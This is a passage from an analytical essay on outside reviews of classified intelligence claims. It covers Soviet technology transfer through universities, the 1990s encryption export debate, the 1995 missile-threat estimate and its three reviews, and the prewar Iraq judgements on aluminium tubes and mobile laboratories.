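The panel and its subpanel both concluded that universities and open scientific communication had been "a very small part" of the problem. Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, had said much the same at a Senate hearing that May. He said Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. He said most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations, and only a small percentage through scientists and students. The subpanel agreed with him and made no estimate of its own. It established that the intelligence agencies' own evidence gave little support to the alarm about universities.

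The scientists could also judge whether behaviour that intelligence officers found suspicious was normal for a researcher. Deutch and colleagues found that some officers distrusted Soviet visitors who spent long hours in the library, as most American researchers would. They also found that government screeners formally reviewed about 7 percent of exchange visitors' programmes and judged about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total, to pose significant problems. In those cases, officials usually changed the programme and let the visit go ahead. The subpanel also criticised American scientists, who often filed reports on foreign visitors late or not at all.

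The main weakness of the finding was that nobody had looked very hard for evidence. The interagency committee on technology transfer had received its task only in late 1981, and the agencies had concentrated on bigger losses through espionage and illegal trade. The National Academy of Sciences panel conceded that its negative finding was "open to varying interpretations". The agencies predicted that Moscow would turn to universities as the West closed other routes. The panel neither endorsed nor rejected this prediction, because it thought nobody could yet usefully forecast what share of the leaks would come through science.

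Its advice on controls therefore depended less on intelligence than on a judgement about costs and benefits. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning that the United States would gain more from doing research quickly than from hiding it. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these tests (National Academy of Sciences):

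- it is developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application;
- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research might meet all four tests without justifying classification. For this "gray area," the panel would have let the government bar citizens of certain countries from a project it funded, or take 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript. The university would have kept the right to publish.

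### From the panel to Directive 189

The panel's main finding took three years to become policy. In February 1983, the White House's *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* started another study. Meanwhile, officials excluded dozens of unclassified papers from conferences that foreigners attended. Physics Today reported in 1987 that several professional societies had protested and a few had begun to censor themselves.

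President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. The directive cites the Corson panel's conclusion that universities were a minor source of the losses. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency must decide whether the work needs classification before it awards a grant, and it may restrict unclassified work only as US statutes provide. The directive is more liberal than the panel's proposal in one respect, because it leaves no gray area between open and classified research.

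However, the exceptions mattered because agencies could periodically review grants for possible classification, so a project that began in the open might later be classified. Export controls also rest on statutes. According to *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, universities later objected to an export rule under which researchers could lose their freedom to publish if they accepted security controls on a government-sponsored project.

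The panel shares credit for the directive with the scientists who campaigned for it. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) called the directive a milestone in a debate that had begun with a Pentagon advisory report in 1976, and said the scientific community had fought hard for it. The panel, whose members had seen secret evidence, gave that campaign a factual finding that the White House could repeat without disclosing the evidence. In 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed that the directive was still in force.

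### A test from Soviet files

Soviet documents later made it possible to partly check the panel's finding. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West detailed papers on the Soviet programme for acquiring technology. The Pentagon published information from them three days before Reagan signed the directive. When the information came out, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, said that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

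Figures in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) fit the panel's ranking fairly well. Three organisations that worked openly or through academic contacts accounted for about 20 percent of the requests from Soviet weapons makers that collectors had completely satisfied. But these organisations supplied only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant, while intelligence services were involved in about 90 percent.

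That 5 percent is an imprecise measure of leakage through science. Soviet intelligence officers also collected material at open conferences, and Soviet evaluators ranked some of it among their most significant acquisitions, including circuit designs for satellite radars. The number of American universities on Soviet target lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60, though the collectors mostly wanted applied technology and engineering. The panel's finding is therefore best supported for basic research on campus. Its statement that no documented loss involved open scientific communication now looks too strong.

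The subpanel probably did not see the Farewell papers, although the West had held them since 1981. The papers contained Soviet officials' own assessments of how effectively their system channelled foreign technology into military use, but the subpanel's members wrote that they had seen "no meaningful intelligence data" on this.

A later National Academies panel did examine them. Its report, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, ranked espionage as Moscow's most valuable channel for acquiring Western technology, followed by illegal diversion of controlled goods and then by uncontrolled technology. The panel cautioned that Soviet officials might have exaggerated their successes to please superiors. It was also unconvinced by the Pentagon's estimate of what the losses had cost the West. The Pentagon had claimed that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6.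 The panel put the average lag at 5–10 years for most technology with both civilian and military uses, and did not think it was shrinking.

### Encryption and the appeal to secret knowledge

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Corson panel had treated research on it as a special case, because academics were already voluntarily showing the NSA their manuscripts before publication. By the early 1990s, companies were building encryption into ordinary software. The NSA feared it would no longer be able to read foreign communications, and the FBI had the same worry about criminals' messages.

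The government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a spare key that investigators could obtain with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. Officials often defended these policies by citing facts they could not disclose, so critics could not answer them.

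Congress asked for an outside study in the defense authorization act passed in late 1993. The National Research Council, which runs studies for the Academies, formed a committee of 16 under Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. Its members included former attorney general Benjamin Civiletti (IEEE, 1996), a former deputy director of the NSA, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Thirteen of the 16 received clearances and classified briefings. The committee relied less on a small inner group than the Corson panel had, but the other three members still had to trust what their colleagues said about the classified material.

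The committee released its report, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in May 1996. Its cleared members had concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, though they accepted that such information often matters in particular operations, such as deciding whether to let a certain buyer have a certain product. The main considerations on each side were already public, and a citizen can weigh them without knowing which foreign codes the NSA can break. Encryption hampers wiretaps and foreign intelligence, but it also protects civilian systems, among which the report names banking, the power grid, the telephone network and air traffic control.

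*NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), by CDT, a group that campaigned for stronger encryption, summarised this as a finding that classified information was "not relevant" to the debate. That slightly overstates the committee's finding, which was that secret details were not essential to the general argument. The finding leaves open how large the secret harms were.

### What the committee recommended

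Dam's committee advised against any law to stop Americans from making, selling or using encryption within the United States. It wanted the government to relax export controls progressively but not abolish them. It recommended letting companies easily export products with 56-bit keys. At the time, the government readily approved only 40-bit keys for general export. The committee would also have allowed exports of stronger products to approved foreign companies that agreed to provide decrypted information in response to a lawful request.

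Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 (2^16) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

The committee advised the government to try key escrow for its own communications before pressing others to use it, because nobody had operated escrow on a large scale and a store of spare keys would be a target for thieves. To help the security agencies, the committee also recommended more money for research into new ways of collecting information, and asked Congress to consider penalties for using encryption to commit a crime.

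### Who changed the export rules

The export rules changed in three main steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with civilian uses. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries, after a one-time technical review.

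The committee's influence is clearest in the first step, when the administration adopted its 56-bit threshold within months. But the administration attached a condition close to the escrow policy that the committee had advised it not to push. By 2000 the rules were looser than the committee had proposed, since foreign buyers of strong encryption did not have to promise access to their data.

Other pressures better explain the later steps. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. After that, companies held to a 56-bit limit were selling customers a product that a modest organisation could break. Software companies lobbied hard, and in 1999 a majority of House members co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The companies complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, and a George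 Washington University survey that June counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The National Research Council committee had warned, though, that ending export controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled that the export rules violated the constitutional right to free speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the administration rewrote the rules before they did. The committee may have made all these challenges easier by undermining the claim that only insiders could judge the policy, but it is hard to separate its effect from that of the lawsuits and lobbying.

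### The agencies' objections

Bruce McConnell, a White House budget official who co-chaired the government's working group on cryptography, called the 1996 report very valuable but said the administration disagreed with it about how to reconcile computer security with law enforcement and national security. The FBI's position was even further from the report's. In 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told senators that unbreakable encryption would let drug traffickers and terrorists communicate with impunity, and the bureau sought access to keys for products sold inside the United States as well. Congress did not pass a law granting it that access.

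Freeh's warning was a forecast that the committee had not really tested. Dam's members had seen only what officials chose to show them, and they reported that nothing they had seen would change the general argument. They had no way to tell the public how much intelligence the NSA would lose under looser rules, and the agencies published no measure of the loss after 2000. The committee's technical benchmark was easier to check. It was outdated by the summer of 1998, although the members had described 56-bit keys as adequate only for the time being.

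## The 1995 estimate of missile threats and its three reviews

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. After the Cold War, Republicans in Congress wanted a defence against small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and in December 1995 they passed a defence bill that required such a system by 2003. President Clinton vetoed it, objecting among other things that US intelligence agencies did not foresee such a threat in the coming decade. They had finished an estimate of the missile threat, NIE 95-19, weeks earlier.

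The Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wanted the defence built, reported in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* that opponents of another missile defence bill also used the estimate in 1996. One senator claimed publicly that the White House had influenced the estimate. Within three years, auditors, a panel under a former intelligence chief and a commission under a former defense secretary had all reviewed the estimate or its subject. The dates in the forecasts they argued about have since passed, so most of the forecasts can now be checked.

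### What the agencies forecast

The agencies judged that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would build or otherwise acquire, within 15 years, a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. The CIA released their estimate, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), with deletions in 2024. The agencies examined 18 countries and rated North Korea's missile programme the most advanced among the hostile ones. Its Taepo Dong 2, then in development, might fly 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres, far enough to hit parts of Alaska and the western end of the Hawaiian chain, but not Honolulu. They thought it could enter service between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest. They judged that Iran and Iraq would each need at least 15 years to build an ICBM, and that India, Israel and Japan could do it in as few as five but were unlikely to want to.

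The agencies considered propulsion the biggest obstacle, and an annex on the physics helps to explain why. The speed a rocket stage gains is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its weight at ignition and its weight when the fuel is gone. If fuel makes up 80 percent of the take-off weight of a single-stage missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres, that ratio is five. An ICBM needs roughly twice the speed, and doubling the speed with the same kind of fuel means squaring the ratio, to 25. The tanks, engine and warhead would then have to fit into 4 percent of the take-off weight. Engineers avoid this problem by stacking several stages and dropping each one when it is empty, but the stages then have to separate and ignite reliably in flight.

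The agencies did not assess Russian and Chinese forces, except for the chance of an unauthorised launch, which they called remote. They also left out terrorist attacks, launches from inside North America and any change in a country's politics or economy that might alter its plans. They accepted that a hostile state could fire cruise missiles from a ship off the American coast, but judged this unlikely.

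### GAO tests the wording

In February 1996 Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, asked GAO whether the estimate was objective and supported by facts, and how it compared with two estimates from 1993. GAO answered with a process review, *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), and did not try to judge the missile threat itself.

They had to write their own standards because the director of central intelligence would not let them talk to the National Intelligence Council. They drew on the published views of nine current or former intelligence officials, three commissions and a CIA manual, and concluded that an estimate should quantify its certainty where possible, state its assumptions, explore less likely futures, include dissents and disclose gaps in the evidence. NIE 95-19 included dissents and disclosed gaps in the evidence but did not meet the other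 three standards.

The estimate's main judgement implied complete certainty, although the estimate acknowledged at the start that long-term projections involve "substantial uncertainties". Elsewhere it relied on words such as "likely" and "unlikely". GAO pointed out that one reader may take a "small but significant" chance to mean one in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in five. One of the 1993 estimates had used that phrase but added "10 to 30 percent".

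The text released in 2024 supports GAO on this point. In its pages on North Korea, the estimate says that a programme more aggressive than expected might produce a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres as early as 2010, enough to reach the western contiguous states. Near the end, it calls the likelihood of any new ICBM by 2010 "low", which is a weaker claim than the main judgement. A senator who read only the main judgement would have missed both qualifications.

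GAO also found that the estimate presented some assumptions as findings, such as the claim that no country would sell an ICBM. The estimate supported this claim with a single paragraph, which cited the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, and supposed that sellers would fear that the missiles would be used against them. It gave no evidence about what the regime's members had sold in the past. It also did not state the warhead weight it assumed for the Taepo Dong 2. A lighter payload lets the same missile fly farther, and the agencies believed that one unnamed country could extend a missile's range by 90 percent by cutting the payload by 70 percent.

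GAO could read the three estimates but not the files behind them. It had interviewed CIA officials for its audit of the nuclear triad, but this time the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department refused to cooperate. The director's office argued that only Congress's intelligence oversight committees could review such matters. GAO could therefore report that NIE 95-19 presented much less evidence than the 1993 estimates, but could not explain why. It suggested that the estimate might have had a length limit, been written at a lower classification so the agencies could share it with a foreign country, or simply had less evidence to present.

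GAO concluded that the 1993 and 1995 judgements, though worded very differently, did not contradict each other. Both sides quoted the audit at a hearing in December 1996, published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1997). John McLaughlin, then the council's vice chairman for estimates, defended the estimate by citing GAO's finding that the judgements did not conflict. James Woolsey, who had been director of central intelligence when the agencies wrote the 1993 estimates, cited GAO's criticisms that the 1995 estimate left assumptions unstated and omitted alternatives.

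### The Gates panel looks for political pressure

Congress also ordered the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, to have a panel from outside the government review the estimate's assumptions and conclusions. Deutch, who had helped examine the secret evidence on scientific leaks in 1982, asked a former director, Robert Gates, to chair it. He appointed six other members, including the physicist Sidney Drell and Henry Rowen, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council. The head of the agencies under review therefore picked the reviewers, most of whom had held senior government posts.

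The panel had the access that GAO had lacked. Its members heard briefings from the analysts and read the background material. Their unanimous report, which Congress received as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no evidence of political influence and called unsupported accusations against analysts "irresponsible". The panel instead faulted senior managers for keeping their distance from a plainly controversial subject and so letting through an estimate that was "politically naive". Gates's own policy views make the finding of no political influence more credible. He told the senators it was "absurd" that the United States could not stop even one stray missile, so he had no obvious wish to protect an estimate that opponents of missile defence were quoting.

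The panel traced much of the trouble to the drafting. The military's missile defence office had asked about threats to the United States, and Space Command had asked about North America and about American forces and allies abroad. The scope shrank to North America as the title changed, and the main judgement left out Alaska and Hawaii. The panel called this omission foolish. After months of delay and the loss of the first drafter, the drafters finished the estimate in a hurry. The holder of McLaughlin's post warned in October 1995 that the analysis was too thin for such an important estimate, and a senior review panel repeated the warning in November.

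Gates and his colleagues also found that the agencies had a stronger technical case than they had published. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a large space rocket, although both had far greater resources than North Korea. A country that secretly bought foreign parts would still have to make them work together. Every country with a multistage long-range missile had flight-tested it, usually for several years. GAO was right that the published argument was weak, but without the background material it could not have known about the stronger case.

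The panel was harsher about the estimate's treatment of motives. The estimate said little about why a hostile country might want an ICBM, on the grounds that such a country lacked the technology. It accepted that the same country could launch cruise missiles from a ship, but dismissed the danger because it found no reason for the country to do so. The panel thought of several reasons. It added that motives affect how hard the engineering is, since a government that only wants to terrorise a city can accept a missile far too inaccurate for an army.

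Gates told the senators that every major error in the agencies' estimates over 30 or 40 years had come from forecasting a single outcome. His panel recommended a standing "red team" of inventive outsiders to look for ways to threaten the United States that the analysts had not expected. He wanted the agencies to commission it themselves, because he believed resentment of Team B had put them off outside criticism for a decade.

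The panel agreed with the agencies on the central question but used softer wording. It thought that before 2010 the United States was "unlikely" to face an ICBM that a Third World country had built and tested itself, even with foreign hardware and advice. It did not rule out Russia or China changing policy and selling a complete missile.

### The Rumsfeld Commission asks what a state could do

The law that led to the Gates panel also set up a nine-member commission to assess the missile threat afresh. The Arms Control Association noted that Congress asked it only to analyse the threat, not to recommend a response. Party leaders in Congress nominated the members and the director of central intelligence appointed them. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official and a severe critic of the commission, wrote in *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003) that the Republican majority broke with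 custom by naming six of the nine.

Donald Rumsfeld, who had been President Ford's defense secretary, chaired the commission. Its members included Woolsey, who had already told the Senate his objections to the estimate, and Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on Team B. But Richard Garwin, a physicist and well-known opponent of national missile defense, was also a member, and all nine members signed the conclusions. They had six months and access to data and experts throughout the government.

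The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) condenses a classified report of 307 pages. The members asked how soon North Korea or Iran could have a missile if its leaders decided to build one, rather than what either country would probably do. They assumed that these countries could get help from abroad, would hide much of the work and would accept lower standards of safety, accuracy and reliability than American engineers. Under these assumptions, a country with a good industry based on the Soviet Scud, a short-range missile, could fly an intercontinental ballistic missile within about five years of deciding to build one. Iraq would need ten years once the United Nations lifted its controls. The United States might not know of the decision for several of those years, so the commission urged the government to review every policy that relied on long warning.

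Estimates of the Taepo Dong 2's reach depended heavily on whether analysts considered a lighter payload. The agencies had given the missile a range of up to 6,000 kilometres. The commission agreed that it could reach Alaska, but added that a version with a lighter load might fly 10,000 kilometres and threaten an arc of the United States from Phoenix, Arizona, to Madison, Wisconsin. GAO had complained about this sensitivity to payload two years earlier.

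The commission and the Gates panel disagreed about how quickly engineers could progress from Scuds to ICBMs. The panel relied on the history of China and India, and doubted that foreign help would shorten the work by much. The commission believed that technology and expertise now crossed borders so easily that those precedents no longer applied. On 24 August 1998 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sided with the agencies. In a letter quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote that the chiefs remained confident of getting the necessary warning of a home-built ICBM.

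### North Korea's launch and the end of the treaty

A week after Shelton's letter, North Korea fired a Taepo Dong 1 over Japan and tried but failed to put a small satellite into orbit. The agencies had expected a test of the missile, and a speaker at a later hearing of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee insisted that the launch had surprised nobody. But the agencies had described the missile as a two-stage rocket and did not know until the launch that it had a third stage. The commission's supporters saw this as just the kind of concealment it had warned about.

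The politics of missile defence changed quickly. In January 1999 the defense secretary, William Cohen, cited the launch, said the threat was growing and added money to the budget for a possible deployment. In March the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which committed the United States to deploy a defence against limited attacks as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton signed it in July, less than four years after vetoing the earlier bill. In September 2000, however, he left the decision to deploy to his successor. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

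Thielmann blames the report and the launch together for a "political tidal wave" that destroyed the treaty. They made it harder to argue that the threat was 15 years away. But many Republicans had wanted a national missile defense before the commission existed, and Bush had promised one in his campaign. The Senate vote was lopsided partly because an amendment committed the country to seek further cuts in Russian nuclear forces, which made the bill easier for Democrats to accept. The commission's influence is also hard to separate from that of its chairman, Rumsfeld, because Bush made him defense secretary in 2001.

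### From "likely" to "could" in the 1999 estimate

In September 1999 the agencies issued a new estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*. They wrote that they had taken the commission's recommendations into account, and they consulted missile contractors about what hostile states might build. They now projected that by 2015 the United States would "most likely" face an ICBM threat from North Korea, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq.

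Part of the change came from new evidence, including the third stage. But Thielmann identifies two changes in presentation that would have made the threat look closer even if the evidence had stayed the same. First, the agencies gave more prominence to what a country could do than to what it was likely to do. For example, they wrote that most analysts believed Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload "in a few years", perhaps by importing a Taepo Dong 1, though nobody was predicting that it would. Analysts' views on an Iraqi missile with a heavier payload ranged from "likely before 2010" to "unlikely before 2015", but these views appeared much later in the text.

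Second, the agencies changed the point from which they dated a threat. They had previously used the date when a country could put the missile into service. They now used the first flight test of a missile or even of a space rocket, which can come years earlier. A senior intelligence official told reporters that it "feels more dangerous" than the Cold War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. 'Serious,' Report Warns*. In the same estimate, the agencies also expected the Russian arsenal to shrink by thousands of warheads, though few readers would have noticed this good news.

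### The forecasts and the tests

The 1995 forecast ran to 2010 and the 1999 forecast to 2015. The commission set no calendar date but emphasised a five-year period, so 2003 is a natural year for a first check.

| | North Korea | Iran | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | Nothing able to reach the contiguous states by 2010 | No ICBM by 2010 | No ICBM by 2010 |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Could have an ICBM about five years after deciding to | Could have an ICBM about five years after deciding to | Could have an ICBM ten years after UN controls end |
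| 1999 estimate | ICBM threat "most likely" by 2015 | "Probably" by 2015 | "Possibly" by 2015 |
| Tested by summer 2003 | Taepo Dong 1, which failed to orbit a satellite | Shahab-3, range about 1,300 km | Short-range missiles only |
| Tested by end of 2010 | Taepo Dong 2, which failed in 2006 and, as a space rocket, in 2009 | Missiles with a range of about 2,000 km; a small satellite launcher | Nothing of longer range |
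| Tested by end of 2017 | Two types of ICBM, both in 2017 | No ICBM | Nothing of longer range |

The main judgement of 1995 turned out to be right, though that does not make GAO's criticism of the reasoning behind it wrong. No new country had a missile able to reach the contiguous United States by the end of 2010, and North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017. The agencies were too pessimistic about the Taepo Dong 2, which they thought might enter service between 2000 and 2005. It first flew in July 2006 and failed within a minute.

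The 1999 estimate did worse, though how much worse depends on what counts as a threat under its own definition. In December 2012 North Korea put a satellite into orbit with a rocket related to the Taepo Dong 2. If a space launch counts, the agencies were right about North Korea with three years to spare, but if only a test of an actual ICBM counts, their forecast was about two years too early. They were wrong about Iran, which had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2017.

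The commission had warned that Iran might test the Shahab-3 at any time, and Iran did so within a week of the report. But by the report's fifth anniversary, as Thielmann pointed out, none of the three countries had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. North Korea first flew an ICBM 19 years after the report, using a new and more powerful engine that several outside analysts have traced to a Soviet design. That fits the commission's warnings about foreign technology, but not its expectation that North Korea would build an ICBM by scaling up the Scud.

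The commission's broader doubts about warning held up better than its timetable. In 1995 the agencies had assumed that a country would need about five years of flight tests before it could deploy an ICBM. By 1999 they accepted, in a passage quoted by the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, that emerging missile powers might need much less testing. In 2017 North Korea flew one type of ICBM twice and a more powerful one once, and Kim Jong Un then declared its nuclear force complete. Foreign experts disagreed about whether the warheads would have survived re-entry. But counting on five years between the first test and the first usable weapon would have been very risky.

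### Why "could" is hard to prove wrong

The commission wrote that North Korea could test an ICBM about five years after deciding to do so, and that outsiders might not learn of the decision for years. Had it written that North Korea would probably test one by July 2003, it would have been wrong. A defender of the actual claim could say that no missile had appeared by 2003 because the leaders had not yet decided, and that one appeared in 2017 because they had decided in 2012. To refute the claim, a critic would need to know when the leaders decided, and then show that a determined effort took much longer than five years.

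The commission also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now" seeking missiles that could threaten American territory, which offers one way to test its forecast. If that meant they had already made the decision, the five years ended in 2003 and the forecast failed. Thielmann concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these governments intended or how fast they could work, or perhaps both. However, North Korea suspended long-range flight tests in 1999 and did not resume them until 2006. A defender of the commission can count the suspension as a change of mind, which leaves the estimate of how fast North Korea's engineers could work untested.

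The commission's best defence is that it was assessing a risk. Before joining the commission, Woolsey had told the Senate that intelligence was most useful when it helped officials reason about a problem, including unlikely events that would be very serious if they happened. If a missile defence takes eight years to build and there is a one in ten chance of a hostile ICBM within five, a government might sensibly start building at once. Nine times out of ten no missile would appear in those five years, but that would not show that the decision had been foolish. The members could also say that they had assessed only the threat and left the response, on which they openly disagreed, to others.

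But this argument depends on the odds, which the commission's public summary doesn't give. A one-in-ten chance might justify an expensive defence while a one-in-a-thousand chance might not, and "could" covers both. Without a stated probability, nobody can grade the statement afterwards with a measure such as the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with what happened.

Forecasters can write about possibilities in a way that others can check. In February 2001 Thomas Fingar of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, among the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with them that decade, and only if it resumed the flight tests it had suspended. Outsiders could see whether North Korea resumed testing, and an Iranian or Iraqi ICBM before 2010 would have proved him wrong. North Korea resumed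 testing in 2006, and no Iranian or Iraqi ICBM appeared.

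## Iraq's aluminium tubes, mobile laboratories and drones

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies finished an estimate of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and later that month Congress authorised the use of force against it. *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (Colby and Baker, 2014) describes the estimate as an important part of the basis for that vote. American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its biological and chemical stocks soon after the Gulf War of that year.

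Three of the estimate's technical judgements were especially alarming. Most agencies thought that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, making biological agents in mobile laboratories and building drones to deliver those agents. The Robb-Silberman commission, named after its two chairmen, gives a detailed public account of how these judgements went wrong in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

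In 1990 the agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq, judging that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that its nuclear programme had been far larger and more advanced than they had believed. They were determined not to miss a revival of the programme, but as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken any major steps to revive it.

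### Centrifuge parts or rocket bodies

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, and American analysts obtained samples. The CIA soon decided that the tubes were probably for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a rotor so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely to be the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

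The agencies took these positions in the estimate:

| Agency | What the tubes were for | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes, with the tubes as "compelling evidence" |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes, because of other purchases and activity |
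| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | No, or at most a limited effort |

The estimate summed this up by saying that most agencies believed, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But those agencies disagreed about which evidence supported that conclusion. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached it without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that it was seeking uranium in Niger, which the other two agencies thought insufficient by itself. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the other two were right about the remaining evidence, the conclusion was unsupported.

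A careful reader of the classified text could have worked this out, because the State Department's bureau set out its dissent at length in the key judgements and said there that it accepted the Energy Department's technical view. The white paper that the CIA released to the public that month said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It did not reveal that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts.

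### What the tests showed

The CIA asked the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory whether tubes of this diameter could be used to enrich uranium. The laboratory answered that they could, but inefficiently. A centrifuge Iraq had built before 1991 with German help could do four to five times as much enrichment as one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

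The CIA also hired contractors to test whether the tubes could withstand the speed of a centrifuge. They spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the estimate reported this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable. In January 2003 the contractors ran harder tests and at first found the tubes too weak. The CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed rather than the tubes. The contractors then sent corrected data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department disagreed.

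All the agencies accepted that someone could make a centrifuge from the tubes, but they disagreed about whether Iraq would want to, so even a perfect spin test could not have settled the argument. The CIA's analysts reasoned that Iraq would build what it could, and that the tubes resembled two old designs. The Energy Department replied that Jesse Beams, who invented one of the designs, had never got it to work beyond a pilot plant, and that the tubes' walls were too thick for the other.

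The rocket explanation was much easier to check. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it made 81-millimetre rockets from this alloy, and the tubes in those rockets had the same dimensions as the ones it was now trying to buy. The Energy Department had circulated the measurements in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's designated experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. They also thought Iraq's specifications were too strict for a rocket, without knowing the specifications for the Iraqi rocket, the Italian one it copied or comparable American ones.

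The center's mistake made the CIA more confident. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. By then almost any evidence would have fitted their theory, because they took Iraq's denials as signs of deception.

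The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets, although some of the evidence was hard to reconcile with this. Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from foreign suppliers, but just before the war it was accepting cruder, locally made ones for the same rockets. The group attributed the tight specifications to frightened engineers who wanted to satisfy a demanding boss and hoped to make the rockets more accurate. The Energy Department had noted that inexperienced engineers often tighten specifications when they copy someone else's design.

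### Mobile laboratories and a single source

Earlier estimates had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In 2002 the agencies wrote with high confidence that it "has" them, mainly because of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile units. That service passed his account to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001.

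The estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had each supplied one report. One of the three took back his story in October 2003. The Pentagon's intelligence service had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts went on using it.

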